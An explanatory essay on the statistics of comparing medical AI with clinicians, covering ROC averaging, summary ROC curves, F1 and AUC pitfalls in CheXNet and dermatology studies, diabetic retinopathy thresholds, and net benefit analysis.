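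If several readers are equally skilled and differ only in their thresholds, their points lie on one ROC curve. Averaging their sensitivities and specificities then gives a point below that curve.

The slope of the curve at a point is the rate at which sensitivity rises with the false positive rate. A reader who lowers their threshold flags additional, less suspicious cases, and a smaller share of them are cancers, so the slope falls as the curve goes to the right. In the equal-width model, the slope at threshold t is exp(d′t − d′²/2), which shrinks as t shrinks. A curve whose slope always falls never rises above any of its tangent lines.

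Now call the curve f. Reader i has a false positive rate of xᵢ and a sensitivity of f(xᵢ). Let m be the average of the false positive rates, and let s be the slope of the curve at m. Because the curve stays below its tangent at m, every reader satisfies

f(xᵢ) ≤ f(m) + s(xᵢ − m)

Averaging both sides over all readers removes the last term, because the differences from the average add up to zero. So the average sensitivity is at most f(m), the curve's sensitivity at the average false positive rate. The two are equal only if all readers have the same false positive rate. Averaging specificities gives the same result, since specificity is one minus the false positive rate.

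Here are three readers who all have a d′ of 2, compared with an AI system that has a d′ of 1.6:

| | False positive rate | Sensitivity | AI's sensitivity at the same false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reader | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Middle reader | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Lenient reader | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Average of the three | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The AI performs worse than every reader, but its ROC curve passes above the readers' average point. That point has a d′ of only 1.48, although every one of them has a d′ of at least 2. At a false positive rate of 0.23, the readers' ROC curve reaches a sensitivity of 0.89.

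The average describes what would happen if a hospital sent each patient to one of the three readers at random. It would miss 23 of every 100 true cases and falsely alarm 23 of every 100 healthy people. An AI set to raise the same number of false alarms would miss 20 cases, so patients as a group would be slightly better off with it. If the readers agreed on a threshold that raised that many false alarms, however, they would miss only 11. The average can therefore support a claim about patient outcomes under current practice, but it can't show that the AI is better at recognising disease.

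The further apart the readers' thresholds are, the more the average understates their performance. The three readers above differ a lot, and real groups may or may not. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (2026) covers nine studies in which dermatologists' sensitivity ranged from 41.8% to 96.6% and their specificity from 29.3% to 97.0%. Some of that variation comes from differences between the studies' patients.

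Readers also differ in skill. According to *Human Versus Machine* (2021), the average of a set of points always lies inside their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. This is true even when readers don't share a curve, but then part of the distance between the average and the best points reflects real differences in skill, and only the rest comes from averaging.

### Fitting a curve to the readers

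Statistical guidance on combining studies of a medical test has warned since 1994 against averaging sensitivity and specificity separately, but the practice is common in medical AI. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer cite a systematic review by Nagendran and colleagues (2020), *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, which found such averages, or measures derived from them, in at least 70% of the publications that compared AI with people.

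Oakden-Rayner and Palmer's alternative comes from meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from many studies. Studies of the same test often use different cut-offs, so their results scatter along a curve, much as readers' points do. Statisticians therefore fit a single curve, called a summary ROC curve, to all the points. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer treat each reader as a separate study.

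To fit the curve, a researcher counts each reader's correct flags, missed cases, false alarms and correctly cleared cases, then picks a formula for the curve's shape. The random-effects version, which Oakden-Rayner and Palmer recommend, allows each reader a slightly different curve and estimates both the typical curve and how much readers vary around it. Readers who judged more cases get more weight. The confidence interval reflects both the number of cases and the number of readers, whereas the usual calculation for averaged rates ignores the number of readers.

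Oakden-Rayner and Palmer fitted a summary curve to the results of the 22 dermatologists in Esteva's photograph test for melanoma. They didn't have the original data, so they estimated each dermatologist's sensitivity and specificity by eye from the published figure. The area under the dermatologists' curve was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.98), compared with 0.94 for the network. They judged only 4 of the 22 dermatologists to be worse than the point marking the group's average sensitivity and specificity, which would be strange if that point described a typical dermatologist.

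So the comparison reverses, and the average dermatologist now beats the network, but the evidence for this reversal isn't strong. Esteva and colleagues gave no confidence interval for the 0.94, but a standard approximation for 33 melanomas and 97 moles gives a standard error of about 0.03. The network's true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.88 to nearly 1, which includes 0.97. After this reanalysis, "on par" is easier to defend than "outperforms the average".

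The method doesn't always reverse the original finding, and it didn't when Oakden-Rayner and Palmer reanalysed a study of knee scans that had found no significant difference between doctors and a network. The doctors' summary area was 0.953 and the network's AUC was 0.937, with overlapping intervals. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer also had the raw data for a study of skin lesions with 301 readers, so they didn't need to read points off a figure. The average points were again well below the fitted curves. With few readers, such as the four radiologists in the study of the chest X-ray system CheXNet, the interval around the curve becomes very wide.

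### Objections to the fitted curve

The choice of formula for a fitted curve can change the area under it by as much as the difference being measured. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer used a model in which a reader's sensitivity equals their false positive rate raised to a power θ between 0 and 1, which makes the area under the curve 1/(1 + θ). For the three readers with a d′ of 2, this formula gives the strict reader an area of 0.84, the middle reader 0.91 and the lenient reader 0.97, while the equal-width model gives all three 0.92. The formula gives larger areas to readers who flag more lesions, so if most of the 22 dermatologists leaned towards a biopsy, the figure of 0.97 may be too high. Given that uncertainty, a difference of 0.03 between people and an AI is too small to be reliable.

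The curve also covers thresholds that perhaps no dermatologist uses. With an area of 0.97, the formula implies a sensitivity of 0.87 at a false positive rate of 1%, a rate that would mean biopsying one of the 97 moles in Esteva's test. An equal-width curve with the same area implies a sensitivity of only 0.63 at that rate. If no dermatologist uses such a strict threshold, the data can't show which figure is right, but that part of the curve still counts towards the area.

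*Human Versus Machine* describes a related problem with an older method, which joins the best human points with straight lines. Doctors choose thresholds that suit their work, so their points cluster in one region, and the straight lines across the rest of the range make the doctors look worse than they are. If few doctors work in a region, performance there may not matter much to patients. The paper recommends a table showing which doctor or AI is best at each combination of prevalence and cost ratio.

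In a blog post about the method, Oakden-Rayner acknowledges two more weaknesses. Some simulation studies have found that summary curves still underestimate performance. Also, all the readers in a typical study judge the same images, so the interval doesn't fully reflect how much the results would change with different images. The interval from 0.96 to 0.98 is therefore probably too narrow.

A summary curve also hides the thresholds that readers chose. The eight dermatologists in Marchetti's study had almost the same d′ when classifying lesions as when deciding whether to biopsy them, so a summary curve would treat the two sets of answers as nearly equivalent. For every 100 melanomas and 100 harmless lesions, though, they would miss 18 melanomas and biopsy 41 harmless lesions if they acted on their classifications, and they would miss 11 and biopsy 53 if they acted on their biopsy decisions.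 The same problem arises with algorithms once someone sets their thresholds. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* (2026), a meta-analysis, reports that one algorithm favoured sensitivity at the expense of specificity while another did the opposite.

### Comparing two kinds of area

Researchers have also tried to calculate an ROC area for readers who give only yes/no answers, without fitting a curve. In *Man against machine* (Haenssle, Fink and colleagues, 2018), 58 dermatologists classified 100 dermoscopy images with an average sensitivity of 86.6% and an average specificity of 71.3%. The researchers compared the network's AUC of 0.86 with a "mean ROC area" of 0.79 for the dermatologists.

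Marchetti and colleagues explain that the ROC area for a reader who gives only yes/no answers is the average of sensitivity and specificity. For the dermatologists, the average of 86.6% and 71.3% is 79%. This is the area under two straight lines, one from the bottom left corner of the ROC plot to the dermatologists' average point and one from there to the top right corner. An ROC curve through the same point would normally lie above those lines and have a larger area. An equal-width curve, for example, has an area of 0.88, higher than the network's 0.86.

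Marchetti and colleagues measured their algorithms both ways, which shows how much the method matters. They tested algorithms from an international competition, as well as combinations of those algorithms:

| | Area from the full range of scores | Area from yes/no answers at 82% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination of algorithms | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Top algorithm in the competition | 0.79 | 0.72 |
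| Average of the eight dermatologists | not measured | 0.71 |

The best combination of algorithms reached 0.86 and the dermatologists 0.71, but about half of that 0.15 gap arises because the algorithms were measured on scores and the dermatologists on yes/no answers. The top single algorithm appears to be 0.08 better than the dermatologists, but almost all of that advantage disappears when its scores are also converted to yes/no answers. The researchers' main comparison is consistent with this. At a sensitivity of 82%, the top algorithm's specificity was 62%, not significantly different from the dermatologists' 59%, while the best combination's was significantly higher at 76%.

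Haenssle and colleagues also compared specificities at the same sensitivity, which is better evidence than their comparison of areas under the ROC curve. At the dermatologists' average sensitivity of 86.6%, the network's specificity was 82.5% and theirs was 71.3%. Some of this 11-point gap comes from averaging the dermatologists' results. Their specificities had a standard deviation of 11.2 points. If all 58 dermatologists were on one equal-variance ROC curve, averaging over that much variation would lower their apparent specificity by about 3 points, and the network would still be ahead by about 8.

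The dermatologists did better when they also received clinical information and ordinary photographs, reaching a sensitivity of 88.9% and a specificity of 75.7%, but the network still had higher specificity. The results support only the claim that the network classified these 100 images better than a typical dermatologist, at a threshold that researchers could identify only after seeing the dermatologists' results.

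The lead disappeared in *Man against machine reloaded*, a follow-up by Haenssle, Fink and colleagues that tested 96 dermatologists under less artificial conditions. The dermatologists had an average sensitivity of 89.0% and specificity of 80.7%, while a network already approved for sale in Europe had 95.0% and 76.7%. The network missed fewer malignant lesions but raised more false alarms, so neither was better on both measures.

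### Grouping doctors by experience

More recent researchers have tested enough physicians to avoid relying on a single average. In *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, Anriot and colleagues (2026) tested 652 physicians and three AI models on cases that included rare and atypical lesions. They grouped the physicians by experience and calculated each group's average accuracy, meaning the share of lesions for which the physicians chose the correct diagnosis from nine options.

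The best AI model, which used only dermoscopy images, scored 72.2%, below the 74.2% average for physicians with more than 10 years of experience. It matched physicians with three to 10 years of experience and beat those with less than three, who averaged 68.2%. An older convolutional network scored 56.7%, below the average of 65.9% for all physicians.

The grouping makes the claim more precise by specifying which doctors the AI matches. But mistaking a melanoma for a mole lowers accuracy across the nine diagnoses no more than confusing two harmless growths does.

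The model did much better than the physicians when the question was only whether a lesion was benign or malignant. LaGrego (2026) reports in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that the model's AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.78 for what the researchers called the human consensus assessment. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82 for the model and 0.65 for the physicians. By the rule that Marchetti and colleagues describe, 0.65 is also the physicians' ROC area for yes/no answers. The physicians' AUC could therefore be 0.65 or 0.78, depending on how the researchers summarise their answers, and that difference is as large as the gap between the consensus and the model.

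The model's specificity was 94%, compared with 65% for the physicians. Together with the balanced accuracy, this implies that the model caught about 70% of the malignant lesions and the physicians about 65%. On those figures the model did better than the average physician on both sensitivity and specificity, but it didn't do better on both than the most experienced dermatologists, who had the highest sensitivity of all.

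A threshold that misses 30% of cancers would be hard to defend in a screening clinic. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) describes PROVE-AI, a study in which researchers fixed their algorithm's threshold in advance, aiming for 95% sensitivity. Of 603 lesions, 95 were melanomas. The algorithm missed 3 of them (96.8% sensitivity) and flagged about 318 of the 508 other lesions (37.4% specificity).

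If the model in Anriot's study had the same error rates on those 603 lesions as it did on its own test, it would miss about 28 melanomas and flag about 30 lesions that aren't melanomas. The two algorithms were tested on different images, so this doesn't show which is better at recognising melanoma. At these rates, the PROVE-AI algorithm is preferable only if missing a melanoma is worse than about 11 unnecessary biopsies.

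## CheXNet: one score for two kinds of error

In November 2017, researchers at Stanford University announced a neural network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin et al., 2017) first supported this claim with an ROC curve and an averaged human point, as the skin cancer study had done nine months earlier. A later revision used a single number, the F1 score, instead. A single score makes it easy to name a winner, but only because its formula already sets how much a missed case matters compared with a false alarm.

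### Radiologists as contestants and judges

CheXNet is a convolutional network that outputs the probability of pneumonia. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained it on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, with disease labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports. For the test, four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience labelled 420 X-rays from the collection. Like the network, they saw only frontal views and had no patient histories or earlier X-rays. Up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view, so the researchers think the test gives a conservative estimate of radiologists' performance.

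The researchers had no independent record of which patients had pneumonia, so they used the radiologists' own labels as the truth. They scored each radiologist against the majority vote of the other three, and CheXNet against the majority vote of each group of three. CheXNet's AUC was 0.788, and its ROC curve passed above the points for all four radiologists and for their average.

A majority vote can be wrong, though. Suppose three radiologists each catch 80% of pneumonias and clear 90% of healthy patients, and their errors are unrelated. Their majority vote on 60 sick and 360 healthy patients would miss about 6 of the sick and flag about 10 of the healthy. A flawless reader scored against that vote would appear to have a sensitivity of only 0.84.

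Stanford Engineering's *Can an algorithm diagnose pneumonia better than a radiologist?* explains that "outperformed" meant agreeing with a majority vote of radiologists more often than individual radiologists did. The university's news story, *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists* (Kubota, 2017), made the stronger claim that the network diagnoses pneumonia better than expert radiologists working alone. The two claims are equivalent only if the majority is always right. In the veterans' hospitals, by contrast, a missed pneumonia could come to light when the patient returned.

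### What F1 counts

F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. If TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A perfect reader scores 1, and a reader who catches nothing scores 0. Correctly cleared patients don't appear in the formula. Here is a reader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 who judges 1,000 X-rays:

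| Prevalence | Correct flags | Missed cases | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 50 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 40 | 10 | 95 | 0.43 |

The reader is equally good in both rows, but F1 falls by half because there are more healthy people to flag by mistake and fewer sick people to find. Adding 9,000 X-rays to the second row, all of lungs so obviously healthy that nobody would flag them, raises the specificity from 0.90 to 0.99 but leaves F1 at 0.43.

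The formula also determines how many false alarms count as much as one missed case. Let F be the current score and D the denominator. Catching one more true case adds 2 to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises the score by about (2 − F)/D. One more false alarm adds 1 to the denominator, which lowers the score by about F/D. A missed case therefore counts as much as (2 − F)/F false alarms, which is 1.4 in the first row of the table and 3.6 in the second.

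This ratio depends on how common the disease is and how well the reader performs. Nobody chooses it, and it may be far from what patients want. Mallett and colleagues cite a survey in which women would accept 500 false alarms in breast screening to find one more cancer. For pneumonia, the ratio of 3.6 is below the average of 6.71 that Chan and colleagues estimated for radiologists, though within the margin of error.

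F1 can also rank readers differently as prevalence changes, even if they are equally skilled. These three all have a d′ of 2:

| | Sensitivity | False positive rate | F1 at 50% prevalence | F1 at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reader | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| Middle reader | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Very strict reader | 0.50 | 0.023 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

The very strict reader has the lowest F1 at 50% prevalence and the highest at 5%. The three readers' average F1 at 5% is 0.34. An AI system with the same d′ could score 0.52 if its developers chose the threshold that maximised F1, and it would seem much better than the readers even though it is no better at telling sick from healthy. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer make a similar objection to average F1, that it understates human performance but not the AI's.

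### CheXNet's F1 scores

For the revised comparison, the Stanford ML Group, which built CheXNet, had five sets of labels for the 420 images, one from each of the four radiologists and one from the network. It scored each set by its average F1 against the other four. CheXNet scored 0.435 (95% confidence interval 0.387 to 0.481) and the radiologists averaged 0.387 (0.330 to 0.442). The intervals overlap, but the group tested the difference directly by resampling and found it statistically significant. One radiologist scored 0.442, higher than the network, and the other three averaged about 0.37.

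F1 between two sets of yes/no labels is the same whichever set counts as the truth, so these scores measure agreement. If CheXNet's labels were the same in every comparison, the two averages imply that the radiologists agreed with one another at an average F1 of about 0.37, compared with 0.435 between them and CheXNet.

The network may have agreed with the radiologists more than they agreed with each other because it recognised pneumonia better, because it flagged a more typical number of images, or both. If one radiologist flags 40 images and another flags 80, the F1 between them can't exceed 0.67, even if the second flags everything the first does. A network that flags 60 images could reach 0.80 with the first and 0.86 with the second. A higher F1 alone therefore doesn't show that the network recognised pneumonia better.

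### Fitting a curve to nine radiologists

The same group tested a successor, CheXNeXt, on 14 chest diseases in *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018). Three specialists in chest imaging set the reference labels by majority vote, and nine other radiologists, three of them still in training, read the same 420 X-rays as the algorithm. The specialists still had no CT scans or laboratory results to check their labels against.

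This time the main measure was AUC. Each radiologist had given only yes/no answers, so the researchers fitted one curve to all nine points for each disease. They used splines, which are short curved pieces joined smoothly, and required the curve to rise less and less steeply. They also assumed that the curve was symmetric, meaning that if radiologists can reach a sensitivity of 0.70 with a specificity of 0.90, they can also reach a sensitivity of 0.90 with a specificity of 0.70.

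The equal-width model from signal detection theory has this symmetry, but real readers may not. The six qualified radiologists together caught 49.5% of lung masses and cleared 93.3% of the X-rays without one. Results at such a strict threshold provide little evidence about how many masses they would catch if they cleared only half of those X-rays. Under the bell-curve model, that one result implies an AUC of 0.85 if evidence from true cases and non-cases varies equally, but 0.80 if evidence from true cases varies 1.4 times as widely. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer say symmetric curves are uncommon among readers in practice. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect and also report six other measures.

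The confidence intervals have a separate problem. The researchers drew 10,000 samples from the 420 images and recalculated the AUCs for each, always with the same nine radiologists. The intervals therefore show how much the results might change with different X-rays, but not with different radiologists. That is enough for a claim about those nine, but a claim about radiologists in general has to allow for the chance that another nine would have done better or worse.

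The radiologists' AUC for pneumonia was 0.823, with an interval of 0.779 to 0.856, or roughly ±0.04. If individual radiologists' AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.05, an interval that accounted for that variation would be about ±0.05 with nine radiologists and ±0.06 with four.

CheXNeXt's AUC for pneumonia was 0.851. Its AUC was significantly higher than the radiologists' for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), by 0.053, and significantly lower for three other diseases. Rajpurkar and colleagues describe its performance on the remaining ten as equal to the radiologists', so they count 11 of the 14 diseases as "radiologist-level". One of the ten is fibrosis (scarring of the lung), where the algorithm's AUC was 0.806 and the radiologists' was 0.897. The interval for the difference ran from 0.198 worse to 0.016 better, so the data don't rule out a large deficit. The researchers never stated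 how much worse an algorithm could be and still count as equal.

### What is left of the CheXNet claim

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer reanalysed the original CheXNet results with a summary ROC curve. The area under the curve was 0.73 for the radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.83) and 0.77 for CheXNet. They conclude that the evidence for a meaningful difference is "not compelling". The interval is wide because the test had only four readers and about 60 cases of pneumonia.

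The figure of 0.77 may be the wrong one to use. It is close to CheXNet's AUC on a separate test of all 14 diseases, where software had extracted the reference labels from written reports. For the 420 images that the radiologists read, the first version of the paper gives 0.788 and a later revision gives 0.828. The revised figure is at the top of the radiologists' interval, so the case for the network is stronger than the reanalysis suggests. However, the radiologists' area is also uncertain, because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer again estimated the points by eye.

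The evidence supports the claim that CheXNet agreed with these four radiologists at least as well as they agreed with one another when reading frontal X-rays without patient histories. It doesn't show that CheXNet diagnoses pneumonia better than radiologists, because four readers are too few to represent the profession and the study relied only on other radiologists' opinions to determine who had pneumonia.

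### Arguments for and against AUC

Adding more healthy people of the same kind to a test set changes F1 but not AUC. AUC also doesn't require agreement on how to weigh the two kinds of error, as *Human Versus Machine* acknowledges while criticising the way researchers apply it to people. If two hospitals ran the same software at different thresholds, they could report different sensitivities and specificities, but the AUC would correctly show that the software ranks patients equally well in both. The same would be true of a radiologist who becomes more cautious after missing a cancer. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer argue that a reader's caution isn't fixed, so a comparison at one operating point may depend on a threshold that nobody would use in a clinic.

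One objection to AUC is that it includes performance at unrealistic false positive rates. AUC can be interpreted as the average sensitivity across every false positive rate from 0 to 1, and half of that range is above 0.5, where a radiologist would be calling most healthy patients sick. Researchers can restrict the area to a realistic range, but Mallett and colleagues point out that the limits of that range are arbitrary and can affect which reader scores higher.

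The problem is worse when a system must raise almost no false alarms to be useful. *PSA*, a forum post about classifiers used in AI alignment, recommends reporting sensitivity at a fixed, very low false positive rate, such as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, as research on privacy attacks does. Under the equal-width model, a classifier with an AUC of 0.99 would catch about 58% of true cases at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and 16% at 1 in 100,000.

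To get an AUC for each reader, researchers usually have to ask for confidence scores, which changes the task. In Mallett's study of bowel scans, radiologists gave scores only where they thought they saw a polyp, even though the instructions asked them to score doubtful spots too. The statistician had to enter zero for all other patients. As a result, only 15% to 47% of the 107 patients affected a reader's curve, and the rest of the curve depended on the fitting method. For one reader, three standard methods gave AUCs of 0.74, 0.92 and 0.95.

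Mallett and colleagues also raised the scores for another reader's only two false alarms from 40 and 50 to 70. This increased the reader's AUC from 0.84 to 0.96, even though the higher scores meant more confidence in two mistakes.

The same study compared reading with and without computer assistance. With assistance, three readers caught 13 to 22 more of every 100 patients with polyps and their specificity fell by 4 to 15 points, yet their AUCs went down. The researchers chose these readers to illustrate the problem, so they may not be typical. Mallett and colleagues reject the defence of AUC that the readers had merely changed their thresholds. They point out that a microscope also changes the threshold at which people can detect abnormal cells, and nobody considers that irrelevant to patients.

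The CheXNeXt results for lung masses give both sides some support. The algorithm's AUC was 0.909 and the radiologists' was 0.886, not a significant difference. At the threshold the researchers chose by maximising F1 on separate images, the algorithm caught 75% of masses with a specificity of 91%, while the fully qualified radiologists caught 50% with a specificity of 93%. Part of the gap in sensitivity arose because radiologists often labelled a mass as a nodule, a smaller growth. Net benefit is one way to compare such results.

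### Recent chest X-ray comparisons

Newer studies still use different metrics. *ReXVQA* (2025) compared the accuracy of AI models and three human readers on questions about 200 chest X-ray cases. MedGemma, Google's medical model, scored 83.8%, and the readers scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. Each score has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so MedGemma's lead of about 13 cases over the best reader is much less certain than its lead over the other two.

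*Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, also from 2025, compared AUCs instead. The AI and the readers looked for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, on 125 X-rays. The AI's AUC was 0.965, while the AUCs of six groups of readers with different levels of experience ranged from 0.607 to 0.908. The AI was significantly better than every group except the best one.

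In other areas of medical imaging, researchers often publish no human AUC. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists 14 studies with an AUC for the AI, and only three of them also have one for humans. The AI's AUC was higher in two of those three and lower in the other.

The choice of reference labels, which mattered greatly for CheXNet, can change an AUC by more than the gap between human and machine performance. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) scored the same models for atelectasis against three sets of labels. One model's AUC was 0.74 against labels based on the images, 0.66 against labels from the "impression" section of the radiologists' reports, and 0.59 against labels from the "findings" section. That model ranked first of seven on the image labels, but another ranked first on the findings labels.

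## Diabetic eye disease: when neither side wins on both errors

The formula for CheXNet's F1 score fixed how missed cases were weighed against false alarms, although nobody had chosen that weighting. Researchers who build AI for diabetic retinopathy have faced the choice more directly. The disease damages the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and can cause blindness. Treatment works best early, so many countries photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and refer anyone with at least moderate damage to an eye specialist. A missed case can lead to loss of sight, while a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary appointment.

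### Two thresholds for one algorithm

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a convolutional network on 128,175 retinal photographs that 54 US ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded. They used only the development images to choose two thresholds. The first gave a specificity of about 98%, close to the ophthalmologists', to allow a comparison with them. The second gave a sensitivity of 97%, because they considered high sensitivity essential for a screening tool.

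They tested both thresholds on new photographs. EyePACS-1 had 8,788 usable images from US screening sites, 683 of which showed disease that warranted a referral. Messidor-2 had 1,745 from French hospitals, 254 of which showed such disease.

| | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| EyePACS-1, high-specificity setting | 90.3% (87.5–92.7) | 98.1% (97.8–98.5) |
| EyePACS-1, high-sensitivity setting | 97.5% (95.8–98.7) | 93.4% (92.8–94.0) |
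| Messidor-2, high-specificity setting | 87.0% (81.1–91.0) | 98.5% (97.7–99.1) |
| Messidor-2, high-sensitivity setting | 96.1% (92.4–98.3) | 93.9% (92.4–95.3) |

Both settings came close to their targets. These results are easier to turn into a decision than those of Esteva and colleagues, who published a curve without choosing a point on it.

Switching from the high-specificity to the high-sensitivity setting on EyePACS-1 finds about 49 more referable images and raises about 385 more false alarms, or roughly 8 for each extra case. On Messidor-2, where referable disease is almost twice as common, the same switch raises only about 3 false alarms per extra case. A target of 97% sensitivity therefore means accepting more false alarms per extra case in some clinics than in others.

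Eight ophthalmologists graded EyePACS-1 and seven graded Messidor-2, and the researchers plotted each one's sensitivity and specificity next to the network's curve. On EyePACS-1, the ophthalmologists' average agreement was 77.7% for referable images and 97.4% for the rest. If agreement means the share of ophthalmologists who sided with the majority, these figures are also the group's average sensitivity and specificity. The network's high-specificity setting is better than that average on both measures. Its high-sensitivity setting finds many more cases but raises more false alarms, so neither the network nor the group is better on both measures.

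The reference standard was also the majority vote of the same ophthalmologists, which favours them because the network had no vote. When exactly three of the other seven called an EyePACS-1 image referable, the eighth ophthalmologist's vote decided the answer and was automatically right. The Stanford researchers avoided this problem with CheXNet by scoring each radiologist against the other three. On the other hand, the network learned from ophthalmologists' grades, so it may share their errors, and Gulshan and colleagues acknowledge that it may do worse on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss. They claim that the network has high sensitivity and specificity, but not that it is better than doctors.

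### A national screening programme

Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, compared a later Google algorithm with the people who did the screening in Thailand. The country had about 1,500 ophthalmologists for 4.5 million patients with diabetes, and its screening programme reached fewer than half of those patients each year, partly because it lacked trained graders.

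The study used 25,326 photographs of 7,517 patients from all 13 health regions. One grader per region, either an ophthalmologist or a trained nurse or technician, judged that region's images. About 12.2% of the images showed moderate or worse retinopathy.

| | AI | Regional graders |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.968 | 0.734 |
| Specificity | 0.956 | 0.980 |
| Cases found per 1,000 images | 118 | 90 |
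| Cases missed per 1,000 images | 4 | 32 |
| False alarms per 1,000 images | 39 | 18 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The human figures pool all 13 graders, whose individual sensitivities ranged from 0.407 to 0.914. As with the dermatologists, pooling people with different thresholds gives a point below the curve they could reach together. Here, though, the pooled point describes the grading patients received, because their region determined who graded their photographs.

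The AI might have beaten the graders on both errors at a stricter threshold. Its AUC was 0.987, which implies a sensitivity of about 0.86 at the graders' specificity of 0.980 if scores for cases and non-cases follow normal curves of equal width. But at the threshold the researchers used, a health ministry would have to decide whether finding 28 more cases is worth 21 more false alarms.

### Net benefit

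Vickers and Elkin proposed a way of putting both errors on one scale in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). By the threshold rule, a doctor who refers patients once the probability of disease passes p_t is treating the harm of a false alarm, H, as p_t / (1 − p_t) times the benefit of finding a true case, B. That fraction is one divided by the cost ratio. Among N people, referring TP true cases and FP healthy people brings a total of TP × B − FP × H. Dividing by N × B gives

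net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

The unit is true cases found per person, after a deduction for false alarms. At a p_t of 10%, every 9 false alarms cancel one true case. The calculation needs only the test results and this ratio, and it works for yes/no answers as well as scores, so it can compare an AI with a doctor.

Suppose an AI has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and a doctor has 0.80 and 0.95. Both have a d′ of 2.49, so on the equal-width model they are equally skilled and differ only in caution. Among 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, the AI finds 95 cases and raises 180 false alarms. The doctor finds 80 and raises 45. The AI's 15 extra cases cost 135 extra false alarms, so the AI is preferable only if a missed case is worse than 9 false alarms. This table gives the net benefit per 1,000 people:

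| Cost ratio | p_t | AI | Doctor | Refer everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 50 | 69 | −125 |
| 9 | 10% | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 19 | 5% | 86 | 78 | 53 |

If only 1% of the people have the disease, the AI finds 1.5 more cases and raises 148.5 more false alarms. The AI is then preferable only if a missed case is worse than 99 false alarms. Most hospitals that would have chosen it at 10% prevalence would now choose the doctor, even though neither the AI nor the doctor has changed.

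A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of p_t, with lines for referring everyone and referring nobody. When an AI outputs probabilities, its threshold changes with p_t, while a doctor's answers stay the same.

In the Thai study, the AI found 28.5 more cases per 1,000 images than the graders and raised 21.1 more false alarms, so it has the higher net benefit whenever a missed case is worse than 0.74 false alarms. If a missed case is as bad as 9 false alarms, the AI's net benefit is 114 per 1,000 images, compared with 88 for the graders and 24 for referring everyone. Referring everyone would beat the AI only if a missed case were worse than about 215 false alarms. If only 1% of the images were referable, a missed case would have to be worse than 10 false alarms for the AI to beat the graders. At Thailand's prevalence, the AI would be the better choice under almost anyone's values,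 even though it raises more false alarms.

### Equal-cost lines and the convex hull

The same comparison can be drawn on an ROC plot. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, write the expected cost per person as

prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × C_FN + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate × C_FP

Two operating points cost the same if the savings from finding more cases equal the cost of the extra false alarms:

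prevalence × C_FN × (difference in sensitivity) = (1 − prevalence) × C_FP × (difference in false positive rate)

Rearranging gives the slope of a line on which every point costs the same:

slope = [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] ÷ cost ratio

With five healthy people for every sick one, the slope is 5 if both errors are equally bad and 1/5 if a missed case is 25 times as bad. When the line is steep, a higher false positive rate is worthwhile only if it brings a large gain in sensitivity. Lines closer to the top left corner represent less total harm from errors.

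The invented AI and doctor are 0.15 apart on both axes, so the line through their points has a slope of 1. Their expected costs are equal when the equal-cost lines also have a slope of 1, which happens at a cost ratio of 9 if prevalence is 10% and 99 if it is 1%. The line through the two Thai points has a slope of 9.75, so the AI has the lower expected cost whenever the equal-cost lines are flatter than that.

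When there are many operating points, the convex hull shows which ones are worth considering. It is like a string pulled tight over the highest points, from the bottom left corner of the plot to the top right. A point below the string can't have the lowest expected harm at any prevalence or weighting of the two errors. The point directly above it on the string has the same false positive rate and a higher sensitivity, so its expected harm is lower. That upper point lies on a straight segment of the string, and its expected harm is a weighted average of the expected harms at the segment's two ends, so at least one end must have an expected harm as low or lower.

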